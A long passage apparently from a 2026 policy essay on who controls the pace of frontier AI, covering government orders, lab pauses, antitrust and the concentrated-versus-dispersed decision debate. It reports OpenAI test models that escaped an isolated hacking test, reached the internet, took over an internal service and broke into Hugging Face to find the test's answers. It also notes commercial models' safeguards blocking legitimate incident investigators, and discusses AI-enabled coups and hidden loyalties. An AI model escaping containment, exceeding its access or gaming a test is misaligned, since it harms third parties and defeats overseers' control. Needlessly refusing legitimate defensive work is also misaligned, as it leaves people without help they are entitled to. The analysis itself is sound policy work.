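The ultimatum looks like a strong example of a concentrated decision. One cabinet secretary chose the question and the deadline, and a week after the deadline passed, his department was removing one of the world's best AI models from its systems. Congress did not vote, and seven months later an appeals court held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

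The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, defends this arrangement. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, arguing that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations, because decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. But AFPI accepts that courts should still be able to review decisions when the government invokes national security, so it too wants more than one person involved.

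The trouble with this reading is that Hegseth asked for unrestricted use of Claude and did not get it, because Anthropic kept its prohibitions. His nearly complete control over his department's purchases did not let him dictate what Anthropic sold. He might have got further with the Defense Production Act, but the courts would then have had a different question to decide.

By early June the National Security Agency (NSA), part of his own department, was reportedly using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, for offensive cyber operations despite the ban. The newsletter Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* adds that several Anthropic staff may have been working inside the agency. It also puts Anthropic's valuation at $900 billion. The Pentagon contract was worth about 0.02% of that, which helps explain why Amodei could afford to refuse. The ban on contractors was a much more serious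 threat, and Lin's injunction came within a month.

The ultimatum also left open what the military may do with AI. "Any lawful use" allows whatever Congress has not forbidden. Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

### The signing that did not happen

Mythos also prompted the second decision. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it gave only a small group of partners access because Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026). By early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release (Washington Examiner,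 *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026).

The White House then drafted an order that would have added to these arrangements. Most of it required agencies to strengthen their computer defences. The disputed part invited companies to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners.

On Wednesday, 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some of the executives were already in the air.

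Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes one source with a simpler explanation, that he "just hates regulation". Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Trump had spoken to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down.

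According to Semafor, the opponents had allies in the White House, including officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. Bessent's faction wanted the order signed, and OpenAI supported it too. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from his movement had asked for something stronger, with mandatory tests. Both the industry and the president's own coalition were divided, and the people who reached Trump last got their way for 12 days.

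### What the signed order allows

Trump signed a slightly different version on 2 June, without a ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits its revival to Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

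1. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

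The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The release to partners would normally come before the public one, so the government and its partners could have a head start of well over a month on the public.

The shorter window is the main change from May. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had won both the 30-day window and the voluntary form. But the May draft was already voluntary and had the same sentence ruling out a licensing requirement, so if Sacks won that point, he did so before the order collapsed.

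The order lets officials see only what a company chooses to show them and gives them no power to stop anything. A developer can decline to take part, or it can take part, be told that its model is dangerous, and still release it on the 31st day. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence through this order, because that would need existing statutory authority or a new law. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that deceives its developers but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

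The White House had to persuade companies to participate, and in late June it was still urging Meta to submit its models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, which officials finished by the August deadline and then decided to show only to participating companies. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could also share them with foreign governments.

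### The month before Washington knew

The order also barely covers models that a company uses only internally. Transformer quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten, who considered the 30 days a reasonable compromise but thought internal use was a bigger question. He said Anthropic had released Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it.

The figure is only a rough estimate, because it comes from a remark by one outsider who gave no dates. But any gap of that kind could recur under the order. A developer may tell the government about a model under development, but it doesn't have to. The order's only time limit, the 30 days before a release to partners, doesn't apply to a model that a company never plans to release.

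Under this order, the officials in *AI 2027* would still depend on OpenBrain or a leaked memo to learn of the danger, because the company uses Agent-4 internally.

Losing a month matters if officials need time to repair software before hackers get a similar model, because the whole review period gives them only a month.

### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone, which began the 18-day shutdown that Rasser describes.

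An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger seems to have been Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Transformer concluded that the government had created a licensing system, and that the system was arbitrary because the government had no agreed threshold for danger and was already feuding with the company.

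Legally, the letter contradicts the order less than it appears to, though the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. The order says only that its section on frontier models creates no licence, and a later clause preserves every power departments already have by law.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the legal basis for Commerce's action novel and uncertain. It explains that export rules cover the release of a technology to a foreigner, such as handing over source code. Someone who prompts Claude gets an answer but never sees the model itself. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the models were available again about a week later. Courts took months to rule on Hegseth's label, so an official who needs only a two-week delay can probably get it before a judge decides whether it was legal.

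OpenAI then held back a model without receiving such a letter. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI was responding to what had happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI had supported the order from the start and might have agreed anyway.

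### One president, many hands

The case for a concentrated decision is stronger here than in the Pentagon dispute. The president cancelled the order after a few conversations, then signed it 12 days later after more conversations. His Commerce Department then sent a letter that made two leading models unavailable worldwide, and a rival firm delayed its own launch when asked. Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that the administration had no reliable process for resolving such disagreements, so policy depended on whom the president had talked to last. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting, and he named Anthropic.

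But each of these decisions was narrow or brief. The phone calls delayed the order by less than two weeks and cut the window by 60 days, but most of the text survived. The officials who revived it had departments to run and still faced the same security problem. All of the order's goals still depend on companies submitting their models and on software owners repairing the flaws that are found. In September Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, which relies on the firms' internal controls, audits and boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

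The letter reached further than the order, but it would not affect a Chinese developer. Transformer reports an evaluation that puts DeepSeek's v4 Pro about three to six months behind the Western frontier in both general ability and cybersecurity risk. Washington can delay an American model for a few weeks, but if that gap holds, it has only a few months to repair the country's software before a developer it does not control has a similar model.

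## From the July 2026 OpenAI intrusion to Anthropic's delayed training run

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The test measured how good the models were at hacking, and OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

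A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Nobody had told either model to attack anyone. RAND's players had faced the same kind of event in Robot Insurgency, but the intrusion was much smaller and caused no deaths.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI later published a technical report whose timeline goes back to the spring. Together with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it gives a fairly full record of who saw what.

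| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders in charge of incidents still did not see the significance in early July |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
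| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took it offline and repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken in | It removed the intruder, went to law enforcement and told the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
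| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual activity in the research systems | Staff began to investigate |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |

Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it at least four days before OpenAI made the connection, without knowing whose model was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but those models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

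The decision on 27 June is the closest thing in this record to the committee's vote in *AI 2027*. A few people on call made it, apparently as a routine matter. They knew that agents in a hacking test were behaving oddly, which is more or less expected in such a test. Axios reported the missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

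OpenBrain's managers had at least read the memo. At OpenAI, one team saw the messages in May, but six weeks later the right leaders still didn't know how important those messages were. A crisis committee needs someone to report a crisis before it can meet about it.

### The response inside OpenAI

OpenAI describes a "whole-of-company response" in which many teams reported regularly to executives, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. It does not describe a single meeting that decided the response. Engineers stopped the hacking tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. By 23 July they had shut down the known work that used the research model's family, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the research model itself. They found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*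 (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the intrusion the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause model training.

Executives presumably approved the larger steps, but the response grew as staff learned more, and nobody seems to have faced a single yes-or-no choice. The board's Safety and Security Committee had no release to halt, and OpenAI mentions it as one of the bodies overseeing safety while the company investigated and made repairs.

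OpenAI has also promised to "clarify decision rights" for this kind of incident, including who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Probably not everyone knew in July who was in charge.

OpenAI's new procedure moves much of the decision about whether to pause away from senior people. When a severe alert arrives, the safety, security and research staff on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The researchers in *AI 2027*, by contrast, needed enough evidence to justify stopping. OpenAI is also building a system that would stop a test if nobody answered the alert. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

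This is a sensible rule for tests, which cost little to interrupt. It will be harder to follow during a very expensive training run, when the people on duty know that every false alarm costs a lot of money.

The "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy proved a less useful threshold. The company has pledged to pause development at that level until it has better controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level. OpenAI itself decides this, and eight days after the disclosure it had not confirmed whether the incident had.

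### The response in Congress and the states

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the intrusion as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion to the public. The crisis helped the sponsors argue for the bill and brought it some attention, but they had already drafted it.

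The bill's reporting rules might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cited. Companies would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured testing. OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they got out. A court might decide that breaking into another company falls outside the test, but the wording is open to dispute.

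New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws, described reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a warning shot. By early September, two companies, law enforcement, Congress and several state legislatures had each taken up part of the matter, but none could settle it for the others.

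### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and the total later reached 1,386.

Many of the signatories were very senior, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who helped to remove Altman in 2023 and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

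According to the statement, the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Society may need a way to gain time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

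It does not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came, rather than a pause now. In practice that means a neutral way to check that a slowdown is happening and that the same rules bind every company at the same time.

The signatories agreed less in their individual comments than in the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thought the effort would work only if it was international, and warned that a bad version could make matters worse. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

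The people who would sit on a frontier firm's crisis committee, or brief it, have said publicly that one firm's decision to stop would not be enough. Their statements are strong evidence of how little one firm can achieve by stopping alone. The claim also gives companies a convenient excuse for not slowing down, though it could still be true.

The companies' leaders soon said similar things. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause in June. On 29 July, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the statement on 4 August (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

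Some temporary slowdowns followed. Steven Adler, the researcher who played the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and complained that companies were making ad hoc decisions and still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

### A weekend of agreement and a day at the White House

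On Saturday, 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the pace of model improvement. He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

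By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang had dissented two days before. His company, Nvidia, designs roughly 90% of the specialised processors used for AI, so it would probably sell fewer of them in a slowdown.

On 29 September, America's technology leaders met at the White House, and six AI companies signed the voluntary accord with Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. With so many of them present, the leaders had an unusually good opportunity to agree on slowing AI down, but they met for a different purpose.

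Amodei credits the accord with advocating safety steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had agreed on with China. It is close to the private channel RAND's players had wanted.

### China and the cost

The most common objection to pacing is that China would not join. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. In July, President Xi Jinping launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose 29 founding members did not include the United States, Britain or the European Union. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, and an agreement to slow future training would not affect the copies people already have.

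There is some evidence to the contrary. China reviews models before release, although the reviews do not cover later changes, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. Washington has also shown little sign of preparing to slow down, so each government can cite the other as a reason to continue. In a cable of 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI and to describe efforts to build rivals from scratch as a waste of resources.

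The other objection is financial. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares. If investors expected progress to slow sharply, even people who have never used a chatbot could lose part of their pensions. Voters and politicians therefore have a stake in the race, whatever a company's committee decides.

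### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

American antitrust law is especially strict about competitors agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more for worse products. A joint slowdown would closely resemble such an agreement, whatever the reason for it. The subscribers still have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives publicly favouring the same policy on the same day is fairly weak evidence of one. The July statement probably carries less legal risk than the September endorsements, since American law generally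 protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act.

The suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. To check that a rival has slowed down, a company would want to know the rival's training schedule, computing power and release dates. Antitrust lawyers especially don't want competitors to discuss these subjects.

The firms disagreed about how much of an obstacle this was. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered its question on the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

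Guidance from regulators would help companies share safety research or warn each other about incidents, and it is much quicker than a new law. But it does not stop private customers from suing. To delay training together, companies would probably want Congress to protect them or the government to impose a rule that made an agreement unnecessary. A crisis committee drawn from several companies might therefore need its lawyers' permission to meet.

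### Six weeks

A company can still slow itself down without an agreement with its rivals. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done so by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

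Anthropic could make this choice alone because it concerned its own computers and model. Amodei writes that "we recently decided" but does not name the people who took part. The company had begun trading on the Nasdaq only that month, and its public shareholders learned of the delay after it had started. Anthropic also set the timetable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

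Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. The announcement followed a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims were overblown. If Amodei's account is right, a small group did decide to slow down, but it faced no emergency, no ultimatum and no obvious deadline except the planned start of the run. Those circumstances are very different from those of the October meeting in *AI 2027*.

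The delay came with several other measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.
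- It tightened its internal security to make the models harder to steal.
- As a trial, it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher. One morning's price is weak evidence, and the rumours may have helped raise it, but investors evidently did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster.

The company's critics were more skeptical. Days before its stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle on a fake pause.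 Outsiders can't yet tell whether the pause was real, but the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to work with might be able to, if they have enough access and are free to publish what they find.

### Two or three days

In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying the run postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even at three days, each week of delay postpones those capabilities by about 12 hours.

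Anthropic has not stopped its research during the six-week delay. Its staff and existing models can keep running experiments and finding better methods. A run that starts in January should benefit from those methods, so it can make up most of the lost time.

The 14-day wait sounds smaller but matters more if it stays in place, because it slows the research itself. Each new model has to wait two weeks before it can help build its successor. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for any model that is significantly more capable than the last. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits.

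| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones | 126 days |

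Gould and Bostock explain that even these delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland calls his estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain and says they generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

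Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the delay against the gap between competitors, while Lifland is measuring its effect on the date when AI becomes dangerous. But if research can make up most of the lost time, the delay also shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks, which may help explain why it was willing to go first.

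The estimate leaves out the benefits Anthropic says it wanted. If the company uses the six weeks to prevent the model's theft or to find a fault in how it trains models, the delay could be worth much more than three days. The AI Futures Project also favours a much longer pause, so it was likely to find this one too short. Still, the estimate's basic point, that delaying one training run while research continues does not delay the research very much, holds up well without the model behind it.

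### Who would hold the brake

Amodei does not want companies to keep making these decisions alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors, and control over the pace of the frontier. Lifland quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block a company's internal training or use of a model, as well as its release, through a defined process that avoids secret and arbitrary judgments. This power would close the June order's gap on internal use. The proposal also reads like a comment on the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

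The law Amodei describes would let one agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, slowing every American developer at once. No body involved in the July events had that much power. But he would leave other decisions to the states and the courts. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and courts could hold companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), who is generally critical of Amodei's essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

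Lifland supports the power to block, but warns that disputed judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so poor. His larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

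## The arguments for concentrated and for dispersed AI decisions

Amodei's proposed law and Lifland's proposed pause would each put a few people in charge of the pace of AI. Some forecasters think that will happen anyway, because events will move too fast for anyone else to take part. Others expect thousands of organisations to keep making the important choices. A few writers fear that humanity could also lose control that way, without anyone voting on it.

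### A government project by 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, has made the fullest case for concentration in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running the effort to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks it is the only sane option.

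His main reason is speed. He grants that regulation may suit a world where AI develops slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. In an example he published ten months before *AI 2027*, officials face a choice very close to the crisis committee's. Safety tests look ambiguous, somebody suggests delaying the next training run by three months, and, according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead.

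Secrecy and cost would keep the group small. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal a model from any ordinary company, so a few hundred researchers would have to work in a secure location under constant monitoring. Few outsiders would then know enough to take part in a decision. Only two or three leading developers could afford computing clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expects them to merge more or less voluntarily. If they refused, a president could try emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act.

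Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent is the spring of 2020. In late February the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. This shows that a government can change its mind quickly, but it is a poor example of a small group taking control, because state governors issued most of the stay-at-home orders and Congress had to vote on the money. Aschenbrenner's project would need Congress too, since he expects it to cost trillions. If Congress can approve that much money in a few weeks, it probably also has time to attach conditions.

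Aschenbrenner's forecast that decisions will be made in a small room is political, and his political forecasts have done much worse than his technological ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked both kinds against events up to 21 May 2026. He had correctly expected power supplies to limit American data centres more than chips did, and models to spend much longer thinking before they answered. He had also expected the leading companies to merge, Congress to vote trillions and a coalition of democracies to form, but none of these had happened. The US government had loosened its export controls when he expected it to tighten them. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he may yet turn out to be right.

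The evidence since May is mixed. The Commerce Department's letter in June showed that officials could take a leading model away from everyone without asking Congress. In September, however, the White House chose a voluntary accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). An intelligence chief leading a small group of senior officials fits Aschenbrenner's picture well. But the companies still owned the models and the computers, and still competed with one another.

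### The small room as a threat

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, also think AI could concentrate power, and they regard that as the danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to obey and officials to turn up for work. Enough of them can stop a coup by refusing, but a leader whose AI can do their jobs no longer needs them.

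A head of state or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody could also build a hidden loyalty into AI that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few people at a leading developer could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade. Forethought's remedies mostly involve bringing in more people. Several bodies would have access to the most capable systems, outsiders would audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and developers would train them to refuse to help with a coup.

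Aschenbrenner also fears a chief executive with this much power, which is one of his reasons for wanting the government in charge. He trusts the government's checks and balances, including generals who refuse illegal orders. But in a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he observes that a chief executive could stage a coup without his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a president whose army ran on AI, so generals who refuse illegal orders would be less of a safeguard.

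Forethought's argument is strongest as history, since coups have failed when soldiers stayed in their barracks. It is weakest on timing, because an army that still needs mechanics and lorry drivers depends on many people who could refuse. Until AI can replace them, a company outside the chain of command can also act as a check, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, provided that its rivals don't supply what it refuses to.

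### Slow adoption and the missing milestone

The best-known case against a single decisive moment is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, and they expect AI to transform society in the way those did. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then people slowly change how they work.

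The last stage usually takes longest, especially where mistakes can kill someone. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and work out who is liable if the system is wrong, and it won't do any of this faster because an AI laboratory has made quick progress. Each hospital, court and employer can also say no. On this view, the pace of change depends on a very large number of mostly routine decisions.

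In a follow-up essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor deny that reaching any particular level of capability will have sudden effects. They argue that AGI will have no unmistakable event like the first atomic bomb test. People define AGI differently, and a system that met one definition would still take years to spread through the economy. If they are right, a committee waiting for AGI would not know when to meet, a problem similar to the one RAND's players had in Two Moonshots.

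Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explain why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*. But two months later, they and members of the *AI 2027* team published a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides thought that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

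Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort people by whether they take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. They think many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, accept the power but mistakenly ignore the obstacles. A scene in which ten people settle everything would fit that view. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

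Kapoor and colleagues want to change the institutions. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask whether regulators could make the trials quicker. They favour dispersion without defending such delays. Their approach gives regulators and professions a lot of work that they cannot do in an emergency meeting.

This case is weaker because most of the obstacles slow the public's adoption of AI. A company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, and *AI 2027* locates its takeoff in that internal research. Hackers don't wait for regulatory approval either. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore much less reassuring than it looks, and a lot depends on how well AI can do AI research.

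Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this possibility. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Progress on checkable tasks has been very fast. In *Import AI 468*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, follows a benchmark of how well AI can improve an open-weight model. The top score rose from 23.2% in March 2026 to 44.7% a few months later. On an extended version, with more than 4,000 hours of chip time, the same system scored 51.6% and beat the human baseline. If a large enough share of AI research is checkable in this way, a fast takeoff could happen before AI can write a paper that reviewers would accept.

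### Models that nobody can recall

Aschenbrenner expected open models to lag a couple of years behind the best models overall, and therefore to spread the benefits without affecting the race. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind, and no committee can switch off the copies that people have already downloaded.

Dubach thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project fails because AI models are harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments could control nuclear weapons because a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can copy it without limit. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would put much more effort into resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it.

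Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the important decision comes before release, and each company makes it for itself. Clark describes how the company Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test its model Inkling. It also trained versions of the model to obey harmful requests, to see the worst a hostile user might get out of it. Those versions gave no new help with dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking, and performed about as well as the open-weight models already available.

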